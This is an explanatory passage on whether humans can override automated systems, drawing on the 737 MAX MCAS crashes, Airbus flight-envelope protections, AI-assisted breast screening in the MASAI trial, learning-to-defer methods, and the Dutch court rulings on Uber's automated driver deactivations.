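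A pilot who corrected only part of each movement would therefore leave the stabiliser further and further out of place. If MCAS moved it 2.5° each time and the pilot moved it back 1.5°, it would be 3° out of place after three rounds. The pilot could pull back on the control column to raise the nose with the elevators, but this became harder the further the stabiliser moved.

The crew also had a formal override. Two cut-out switches between the pilots disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. The pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

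On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had to bypass this feature for MCAS, which was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. As a result, pulling back, a pilot's most natural reaction to a falling nose, did not stop MCAS.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, the flight-control software MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty, and pilots had not been told that MCAS existed.

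The left sensor read about 21° too high. It set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The captain countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less. *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the first officer pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force near the end. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches.

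The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, used the cut-out switches and flown on to their destination, so the override could work. But they had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who was free to watch and think while the others flew. KNKT found that the crew's report of the defects was incomplete, and nobody fixed the problem before the next flight.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, not just the software. *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (DW, 2019) reports that these included a lack of proper pilot training. Better-trained pilots might have used the cut-out switches. However, it is hard to train pilots to deal with a function they have never heard of, and *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reports that the investigators also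 cited the lack of information on how to handle such a failure.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered changes to the aircraft's operating procedures but let it keep flying. In the order, the FAA reminded crews to use the cut-out switches if the stabiliser moved without a command.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The MCAS software pushed the nose down, and the crew stopped it with the cut-out switches. The switches also disconnected the stabiliser's motor, leaving the stabiliser tilted nose-down. The engines were still at take-off thrust and the aircraft was flying far too fast. The force of the air on the tail apparently made the manual trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser, too hard to turn.

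Flight data showed that the electric motor was working again nearly three minutes later, so someone had probably restored the switches. The crew trimmed the nose up only briefly before MCAS acted again. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued in 2022 that the crew could have recovered by managing the emergency properly under existing procedures. With less thrust, for example, the wheel would have been easier to turn. Recovery may have been physically possible, but the crew had to reduce thrust, correct the stabiliser with the electric motor and then disconnect it, while a false stall warning indicated that they were flying too slowly. A designer also has to consider how many ordinary crews would manage this.

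### What Boeing assumed about pilots

According to the Indonesian report, quoted in *Lion Air Flight 610*, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem immediately and override MCAS with the manual controls. Doing so would "not require exceptional piloting skill or strength".

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that certification guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and considered the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 1.1° in four seconds and by the full 2.5° in ten.

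The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the faulty sensor that might cause it. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the shaking control column and conflicting instruments that both airline crews faced. Their reaction times are a poor guide to how quickly a crew would respond with those distractions.

Investigators also criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. In the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, blames both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight.

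The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ too much. It activates only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the software has to stop using both. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

### Limits that pilots can push through

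The A330's protections are often called hard limits because the pilot cannot exceed them in normal law. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Its controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches the edge of the flight envelope, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it. Soft limits fit Billings's principle that the human must remain the final authority.

Hard limits let a pilot demand the most the aircraft can safely do without judging exactly where the limit is. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 lost both engines after hitting birds, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River in New York. He held the sidestick fully back just before touchdown, which could have stalled an unprotected aircraft. The computers kept the angle of attack below the stall angle, and all 155 people aboard survived. However, the NTSB found that the computers had weakened his last nose-up inputs, so the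 nose didn't rise as far as he wanted.

In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, also an A330, over the Atlantic. The computers changed to alternate law, which removed the stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. That protection would probably have prevented the stall.

Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Pulling out of the dive put about twice as much load on the aircraft as it was designed to withstand in normal service. Parts of the tail broke off, but the crew landed safely. A hard limit on load might have prevented the recovery, but hard limits on bank and pitch might have prevented the dive. The 747 had neither soft nor hard limits, so the case is only indirect evidence for either.

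Hard limits are most dangerous when false sensor readings agree. The ATSB notes that the A330's checks would reject the correct angle of attack if two sensors were wrong in the same way. Airbus had considered such a failure extremely improbable. In 2014, two sensors on a Lufthansa A321, a smaller Airbus, froze in similar positions. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The crew later switched off an air-data unit, which disabled the protection that had pushed the nose down.

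Flight 72 was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which bad data from one unit made an A330 or A340 pitch down, and nobody died. If hard limits prevent even one fatal stall in that many hours, their benefit outweighs this particular risk. It is hard to know how many they prevent, because flights where the limits take effect usually end normally and the pilots might have recovered anyway.

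The 737 MAX accidents also show that a function can be unsafe even when pilots can push against it. How far and how often the computer can move the control surfaces may matter more than whether the limit is hard or soft. The A330's false commands were brief and could move the elevators by no more than 10°, but the original MCAS could repeat its command until the pilots no longer had the strength to counter it.

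### From a formal override to a usable one

Pilots can use an override only if they can see the fault, know the remedy, and have the time and physical means to apply it. The hit rate in the override inequality covers only some of these conditions, because pilots can recognise a wrong command and still fail to stop it.

| Flight | Could the crew see the fault? | Did they know the remedy? | Did they have time? | Did they have the physical means? |
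| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qantas 72, October 2008 | No, the display reported a different fault | No | Two minutes, too little without guidance | Yes, a switch |
| Qantas A330, December 2008 | Yes, well enough to follow the procedure | Yes | Yes, they needed 28 seconds | Yes, a switch |
| Lion Air 610 | Only its effects | Apparently not | Several minutes, but with constant interruptions | Yes, until the final dive |
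| Ethiopian 302 | Yes, at least in part | Yes, in part | Very little | The switches worked, but the wheel was too hard to turn |

Suppose that three of the four conditions are each met 90% of the time, the fourth is met only 10% of the time, and all four are independent. The override then works about 7% of the time. Making one of the stronger conditions certain raises this only to about 8%, while raising the weak one to 90% brings it to 66%. Airbus's new procedure was effective because it addressed the weakest condition for Qantas crews, knowing what to do. The order to use the cut-out switches helped the Ethiopian crew with the same condition, but it did not make the wheel easier to turn.

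### Detecting a struggle for control

A computer could also help by detecting when it and the pilot are working against each other. Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the engineering school ISAE have studied this with ground robots. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) divides authority over a resource, such as a steering wheel, into three rights of increasing strength. Access lets an agent use the resource when it is free. Preemption lets the agent take it from the other. A control guarantee prevents the other from taking it back.

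If both agents have the right of preemption, each can keep taking the resource from the other, which Mercier and colleagues warn may be inefficient or even dangerous. The Lion Air captain and MCAS took control of the stabiliser from each other more than 20 times. The cut-out switches would have given the captain a control guarantee, meaning that MCAS could not take the stabiliser back. On Qantas 72, the computers had a control guarantee for about two seconds.

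The proposed software represents the plans of the human and the machine as a graph of tasks and the resources they need. It reports a conflict if the human and the machine are both using a resource that only one can use at a time, or if a resource that a task depends on disappears. It then looks for a new plan and can inform the human or transfer authority.

In one experiment, 14 people steered a robot by remote control to identify targets. A simulated battery fault then made the robot start returning to base. Three indicators on the screen showed the change, but ten of the 14 did not understand it and kept trying to identify the target. Eye tracking showed that seven of those ten had looked at one or two of the indicators. The four who understood had all looked at the battery indicator and at least one of the others. People can look at an alarm without understanding it, which helps explain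 how trained pilots could miss the meaning of a whole series of alarms.

In another experiment, with 12 people, the software replaced the video picture for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Ten people gave up control immediately. The other two said they had understood the message but thought there was still enough time to stay near the target. They knowingly contested the robot's decision, whereas most people in the first experiment had opposed it without realising.

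This is encouraging, although the groups were small and steering a robot is much less demanding than flying an airliner in an emergency. A bigger problem for aircraft is that the robot was right. If its battery sensor had been faulty, the same message would have persuaded most people to accept a mistake. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) sorts conflicts by who disrupts the plan and whose plan suffers, and includes cases in which the machine's plan does not match measurements. But if the measurement is wrong, the software may attribute the conflict to the human. In the 2010 paper, the robot takes over steering from an operator who drives too close to an obstacle, and a faulty distance sensor could make it do this to a careful driver.

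A message to a pilot should therefore give the evidence for the computer's action, so that the pilot can judge whether to contest it. On Lion Air 610, such a message could have warned that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended the 737 MAX to have this alert, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

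## Medical images: AI that decides which cases a human reads

The crew of Lion Air 610 could feel the aircraft's nose dropping, even though they did not know why. A doctor who shares X-ray images with a computer may get no such warning, because the computer can decide a case that the doctor never opens. But in the best-tested arrangement, used in a large trial in Swedish breast screening, at least one radiologist read every image, and software decided whether a second one read it too.

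### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the vast majority of women screened do not have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the examinations that most need a second reader.

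The software, a commercial product called Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain what followed from the score:

- Examinations that scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist.
- Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists.
- Roughly the top 1% also carried a flag for extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

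Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten women had one reader instead of two.

The radiologists saw the risk score in their list of cases and again beside the image. For scores from 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots. The display hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were supposed to turn them on only after reading the image themselves. This let them form their own opinion first, although the risk score had already given them a rough idea of what to expect.

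The radiologists had full authority over the result and could recall a woman with a score of 1 or clear one with the extra-high flag. They had less authority over how many radiologists read each case. A radiologist reading alone could get a second opinion that the software had not assigned by referring a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The published procedure includes no way to skip the second reading of a high-scoring case.

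In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first report on the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the final decision to radiologists. Doing so keeps false positives down and is a practical way to meet medicolegal requirements, which now include duties to oversee some high-risk AI.

### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to software-supported screening or to standard double reading without software. The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

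*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

| | With software | Standard double reading |
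| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. The trial did not measure reading time, but Lång and colleagues estimate that the software saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work on the first 80,000 women, assuming a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

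Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the smaller workload. The observed rate was 12% lower with the software, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The software therefore met the limit, but the upper end of the interval was only just below it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by crediting the software with a 12% reduction, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the difference as nonsignificant.

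There is better evidence that the software helped radiologists find more cancers. Counting interval cancers, screening found 80.5% of all cancers diagnosed in the software group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. However, screening with the software found 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without it. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed. Hernström and colleagues report that most were small invasive cancers and that the least aggressive type of non-invasive cancer did not increase, which favours the first possibility. Later screening rounds should make this clearer.

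The trial also changed several things at once. The software allocated readers, told them the risk and marked suspicious spots. The marks and risk scores may have helped readers find extra cancers, while the loss of the second reader may have led to others being missed. A third group with two readers and the software's marks would have shown how many cancers, if any, were missed because of the allocation itself.

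### Learning which cases to hand over

MASAI's designers chose the cut-off for a second reader themselves. In a method called learning to defer, a computer instead learns from examples which cases to keep and which to hand to a human. The method trains a classifier, which gives an answer for each image, together with a rejector, which sends each image to either the classifier or the human.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed the method as an improvement on rejection learning, in which a model passes on the cases where its confidence is low. Rejection learning applies the same penalty to every case passed on, so it does not account for how well the human will do. The paper's example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. With rejection learning, the model would pass these cases to a doctor even if the doctor was worse at them, whereas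 a model that had learned to defer would answer them itself.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a general loss function for the whole system. In its simplest form, let *r* be 1 if the rejector sends an image to the human and 0 if it doesn't. Let *C* be 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and *D* be 1 if the doctor's answer is wrong, and let each be 0 otherwise. The loss is

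*L* = average of (1 − *r*)*C* + *rD*

This is the share of images that the whole system gets wrong. To minimise it, the rejector should send an image to the doctor whenever the doctor's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. A designer can also add a penalty for using the doctor's time, and the doctor's chance of being right must then exceed the classifier's by at least that penalty.

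Suppose a clinic has 1,000 images of three types, with these invented accuracies:

| Type of image | Number | Classifier's accuracy | Radiologist's accuracy | Who should decide | Expected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 700 | 99% | 97% | Classifier | 7 |
| Dense tissue | 200 | 80% | 90% | Radiologist | 20 |
| Blurred | 100 | 70% | 60% | Classifier | 30 |

The classifier alone would make 77 errors and the radiologist alone 81. Together they make 57, so *L* is 0.057. If rejection learning sent the radiologist every image with a confidence below 85%, that would also include the blurred images, and the total would be 67 errors.

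The loss is hard to minimise directly because each error counts as either 0 or 1, so a small adjustment to the model usually changes nothing. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides 100% among all the answers, and the loss for each training image is

−log *p*(correct answer) − *w* log *p*(defer)

where *w* is 1 if the human got this image right and 0 if not. Training therefore raises the share of the correct answer, and it also raises the share of "defer" on images that the human gets right. For a dense image that the classifier considers 80% likely to be healthy, the ideal shares are 42% for "healthy", 11% for "cancer" and 47% for "defer". "Defer" is the largest, so the image goes to the radiologist. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution to the smooth loss makes the same decisions as the ideal solution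 to the original one.

Training both parts together lets the classifier specialise. Suppose a different classifier is right on only 60% of dense images but on 80% of blurred ones. Alone it would make 107 errors, many more than the first classifier. With the radiologist reading the dense images, the total falls to 47. But specialisation also makes the radiologist harder to replace, because the specialised classifier is a worse fallback than the ordinary one when nobody is available to read the dense images.

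### Errors in the images nobody reads

In the clinic's original arrangement, the radiologist reads only the 200 dense images. The other 800 contain 37 of the 57 errors, and the radiologist's hit rate for those 37 is zero, regardless of skill or care.

The 7 errors in the clear images are especially hard to find. The classifier is about 99% confident in its answer for every clear image, so its confidence doesn't distinguish the 7 wrong answers from the 693 right ones. The rejector can't find them either, because it uses the same image and was trained on the same examples. The drifting gauge in the six-loop plant caused a similar problem, because the only component checking its reading registered it as normal.

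The first MASAI report lets us estimate how many cancers such an arrangement might miss. Among the first 40,000 women in the software group, 30,464 had a score from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. If nobody had read these images, screening would have missed at most six of the 244 cancers it found, and radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings. Researchers have simulated similar policies with older data. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes one study that considered leaving the images with the lowest 60%, 70% or 80% of scores unread.

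The low count of six includes only the cancers found by radiologists, who may have looked less carefully because they knew that the software considered these women low-risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. If the same was true in MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the software group had a score of 9 or lower, so they probably had only one reader. Some may have been invisible on the mammogram, in which case a second reader would not have helped.

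A human reader may also have information that the software lacks. Radiologists recalled 440 women with scores from 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A clinic that left low-scoring images unread would need to send every woman with symptoms to a doctor, whatever her score. MASAI did not test leaving images unread, and Gommers told ecancer that the trial's results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

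### When the images change

A rejector learns from past images and may fail on images that differ from them. A clinic might buy a different X-ray machine, for example, or start screening younger women. If the classifier becomes less accurate but stays just as confident, the rejector will keep sending it the same cases. MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one version of the software, so its results provide little evidence of how reliable the scores would be after such a change.

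The usual reply is that clinics should monitor the software. Suppose a new machine raises the classifier's error rate on clear images from 1% to 5%, and a radiologist reads a random 35 of the 700. The chance that the sample contains at least one error rises from 30% to 83%, so a few such samples would reveal the problem. But each sample would catch only one in twenty of the errors, so monitoring protects future patients much more than current ones.

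This kind of check takes a lot of radiologists' time because breast cancer is rare. In MASAI's low-risk group, radiologists had to read about 5,000 examinations to find one cancer. Reading a random sample large enough to show that missed cancers had doubled would use up much of the time the software had saved. Clinics can compare the software's scores with cancers diagnosed later, but interval cancers may take two years to appear.

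Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test new versions of the software on them. These tests can reveal a bad update before a clinic installs it, but not a change in the clinic's own patients or equipment. They also need more than one measure, because an update can look like a clear improvement without catching more of the cancers that radiologists miss. In the Norwegian study, the newer version of the software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers.

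Failures are easier to handle when the software detects them, because the cases can go to humans instead. In the trial, the software produced no score for 368 women, and their examinations went to standard double reading. A confident wrong score would not trigger this fallback.

### When the reader's work changes

Learning to defer also needs an estimate of the human's accuracy. The training data usually come from people reading an ordinary mix of cases, but the finished system gives them a different mix. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the ordinary work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and few signs of cancer. A radiologist who reads only difficult images may become more alert, tire sooner or start to see cancer where there is none, so the 90% accuracy in the example might no longer apply.

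MASAI is encouraging on this point. In the first report, one in 14 women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 with lower scores. The researchers deliberately showed readers the scores, expecting this to make them more cautious about clearing high-risk cases and less likely to recall low-risk ones by mistake. As they had hoped, the trial found more cancers with almost the same number of false positives.

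But the trial can't show how years of such work would affect a radiologist's skill. It randomly assigned about half the women to ordinary double reading by the same radiologists, who therefore kept practising on the full mix of cases without help. This resembles Bainbridge's advice that operators should control the process by hand for part of each shift. If a hospital used the software for every woman, its radiologists would lose that practice unless the hospital arranged for it. Lång and colleagues also warn that evidence of the software's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much.

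A person's accuracy can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system that assigns cases on the assumption that accuracy is constant will send a tired reader too many cases and a rested one too few.

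Mou and colleagues trained rejectors that take account of the time and, in one version, of whether the human's recent answers were right. They tested these rejectors on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the working week. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new rejectors raised performance from 0.79 to 0.84 for a general group of radiologists and from 0.77 to 0.81 for an emergency department. These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers exaggerated the changes in the simulated radiologist's accuracy to make the methods easier to compare.

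They also used the real answers of three people who had labelled ordinary photographs. The version that tracks recent answers improved the system's accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding all feedback about the person's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The system had mostly learned when in a session each person tends to do badly, so it might take cases away from a radiologist who is still alert at the end of a shift.

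*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that keeps learning while it is in use. In its hardest setting, experts drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing, and are not always available. The method handles changes in people better than a fixed rule does, but it still requires feedback on who was right, which can take years in cancer screening.

The computer's information is also limited, because it can measure the radiologist's performance only on the cases it defers. If it classifies the radiologist as tired and stops deferring, it gets no data that would show a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to check. These occasional cases would also help to keep the radiologist in practice.

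### Who is better at delegating?

Learning to defer assumes that the computer should delegate. A designer could instead let the human decide which images to hand to the AI, as in explicit allocation. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using experiments where either a person or an AI could classify each image. The AI was better than the people when each worked alone. The combined result was better than the AI's own when the AI delegated images to people, but not when people delegated images to the AI.

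In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a 2019 working paper on the experiments, Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated poorly because they lacked metaknowledge, meaning that they could not correctly judge which images they were able to classify. A person who follows the rule "delegate when you are unsure" will still delegate the wrong images if their confidence doesn't match their ability. The paper rejects the explanation that people disliked handing work to a machine, as Lehman's participants did. Participants seemed to appreciate the AI and tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy the researchers gave them.

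In an invented example, an AI classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a person classifies 70 correctly. The AI is unsure about 30 images and gets only 12 of them right, but it gets 68 of the other 70 right. If it delegates the 30 and the person gets 21 of them (70%) right, the total rises to 89. Delegating raises the total as long as the person is right on more than 40% of these images. This fits another finding in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, that the AI gained even from working with people who performed poorly.

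Now suppose the person delegates 30 images and keeps 70. If the person's confidence has nothing to do with their accuracy, they get 49 of their own images right and the AI gets 24 of the others, for a total of 73, compared with 80 for the AI alone. To match the AI, the person would have to be right on 80% of the images they keep, and so would need to be fairly good at recognising which images they are likely to get wrong.

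These results support implicit allocation, as did the experiments by Morris, Rouse and Ward and the first air traffic trials at Valenciennes. The new results may apply less to radiologists, who have years of experience and may know their limits better than people classifying pictures in an experiment. However, radiologists often learn about a missed cancer long afterwards or not at all, which makes it hard for them to discover their limits.

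The AI's advantage also depends on its own metaknowledge. In the example, it was uncertain about most of the cases it got wrong. If the images change, an AI may be confident and wrong much more often, and it would then delegate badly for the same reason the people did.

### What would a veto add?

A veto over the software's result clearly mattered in MASAI. The instruction to recall women with the extra-high flag was the closest thing to a command from the computer, and the radiologists often declined to follow it. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged in the whole trial, or about 255. The first report breaks down an earlier part of the results by score:

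| Software's score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 440 | 36 |
| 10, without the flag | 2,385 | 227 | 72 |
| 10, with the flag | 490 | 189 | 136 |

If the radiologists had recalled all 490 flagged women, they would have recalled 301 more, and false positives in the group could have risen from 617 to as many as 918. So the right to refuse may have prevented an increase in false positives of up to 49%.

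In the whole trial, radiologists cleared about 400 flagged women, and the software group had 82 interval cancers. Even if all 82 were in flagged women, at least 318 of the 400 refusals, or about 80%, were not followed by an interval cancer. The true share is probably higher, because many interval cancers have lower scores. Some of these refusals may still have been wrong, because the women could have had slow-growing cancers that a later screening would find.

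This is unusually good evidence for a human right to overrule a computer, and the override inequality helps to explain it. In the first report, radiologists found cancer in 28% of the flagged women, so an automatic recall would have been wrong for most of the rest. Vetoes would matter less if the hospital flagged only women with a much higher risk. The instruction also let radiologists dismiss obvious false positives, so many of the refusals were part of the plan.

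Radiologists also recalled 440 women despite low scores of 9 or less, and found 36 cancers. These recalls found cancer much less often than recalls of flagged women, but without them those 36 cancers would have gone undetected for longer.

The software could also have a limited veto over the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious, but the software could not replace their decision. This protects the radiologists' independent judgement better than MASAI's procedure, but it still requires two readings of each mammogram.

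In learning to defer, the human already decides the deferred cases, so a veto would matter only for the cases the classifier keeps. Suppose the radiologist in the clinic example checks all 700 clear images, contests 60% of the classifier's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, and each contest reverses the answer. The radiologist would correct about 4 errors and cause about 14 new ones. If all the corrected errors were missed cancers and all the new ones were needless recalls, the veto would reduce the total harm as long as a missed cancer did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a needless recall. That is quite plausible, but the radiologist would have to read 900 images instead of 200, so the classifier would save hardly any work.

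A veto over the allocation would take less work, because the radiologist could claim any case from the classifier without checking them all. Fügener and colleagues' results suggest that people would choose badly if they claimed the cases they felt confident about. They might choose much better if they relied on information the classifier doesn't have, such as a lump, a family history or a note that the X-ray machine has been repaired. To do this, the radiologist would need a list of the cases the classifier has kept, with the relevant notes.

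Mou and colleagues also recommend that experts remain able to override their system, since a model that wrongly rates a person as unreliable will take over more cases and reduce human oversight just when it is mistaken. A radiologist wrongly rated this way could take cases back. But a tired radiologist may also feel able to continue, and the system would have no recent answers from them to check this against. The clinic could settle the matter by giving the radiologist a few cases whose correct answers are already known.

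## Platform work: contesting an algorithm's decisions in law

A radiologist can recall a patient even when screening software advises against it, but a driver has no comparable power over Uber's software. The software selects which driver is offered a trip and sets the pay. It also checks for signs of fraud, and a driver it flags may lose access to the app and the income from it. This use of software to assign work, set pay and discipline workers is called algorithmic management.

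In process-control terms, the platform uses implicit allocation. But a plant's allocator exists partly to relieve its operator, while a platform's serves customers and the company, whose interests may conflict with the driver's.

ComplyCloud describes how Uber's "batched matching" groups the nearest drivers and passengers, then finds the best set of pairs within the group. Suppose driver A is 2 minutes from the first passenger and 4 from the second, while driver B is 3 minutes from the first and 9 from the second. If A picks up the first passenger and B the second, the passengers wait 11 minutes in total. The other pairing cuts the total to 7, so the system sends A to the more distant passenger. This may look like a mistake to A, who can't check without knowing where B is.

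A driver may be able to decline an offer, but declining doesn't bring back a trip that went to someone else. It may also put the driver at a disadvantage. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that some platform workers accepted orders for unsafe work because of bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures.

When the software flags a driver for fraud, the driver knows whether they cancelled a trip to cheat or because the passenger never turned up, while the software has only a pattern in its data. A right to contest should therefore catch more mistakes in suspensions than in the allocation of trips, where drivers are less well informed.

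### Uber's two reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It allows some exceptions, but the person must then usually be able to demand human intervention and contest the decision.

Members of a British drivers' union and a driver in Portugal used these rules in three Dutch court cases against Uber and Ola, a similar company. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one case involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. The other two concerned access to data, including information about how the companies' software allocated trips and scored drivers.

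Uber argued that people had made the deactivation decisions. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber said that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

The same court found against Ola on one point, requiring it to disclose the logic behind a fully automated decision. It was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to this information (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The drivers' lawyer told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, no court had previously found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

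The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a stricter view of Uber's reviewers on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, describes how fraud software applied dozens of rules and two members of the risk team then made a decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts also. Uber had told the drivers that its decisions were final, and in three of the four cases its messages gave no details of the alleged fraud.

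The court found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions about those three drivers, and it saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. It therefore treated the decisions as fully automated and unlawful. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court regarded the human reviews as only symbolic.

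The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and the court accepted the interview as plausible evidence that a human had really intervened.

The court had good reason to give an interview with the driver more weight than a second reviewer's signature, because the interview adds information that the file lacks. Suppose each of two reviewers spots 60% of mistaken accusations. If they judge independently, both miss only 16% of the mistakes. But if they read the same file from the same software and make the same errors, they miss 40%, as a single reviewer would.

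However, an interview doesn't prove that the reviewer listened. The court tested whether a person took part in the decision. That person could still have been wrong, and the court did not have to decide whether the fourth driver had committed fraud.

### What the companies had to explain

The two data-access cases covered the ordinary commands that drivers receive all day. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring the probability of fraud all met the legal test for automated decision-making. The court gave the companies two months to provide the information, with daily penalties if they failed.

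According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three judgments, a company must name the factors in a decision and their respective weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect those secrets by giving partial information, so a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate.

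Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions. A driver cannot use it once a human plays a meaningful part in the decision, even if the decision rests mainly on an algorithm's output. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap somewhat. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a platform's fraud score could count as an automated decision even if an employee formally deactivates the worker's account, but the case was about lending and did not settle this for platforms.

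### Rulings and claims since 2023

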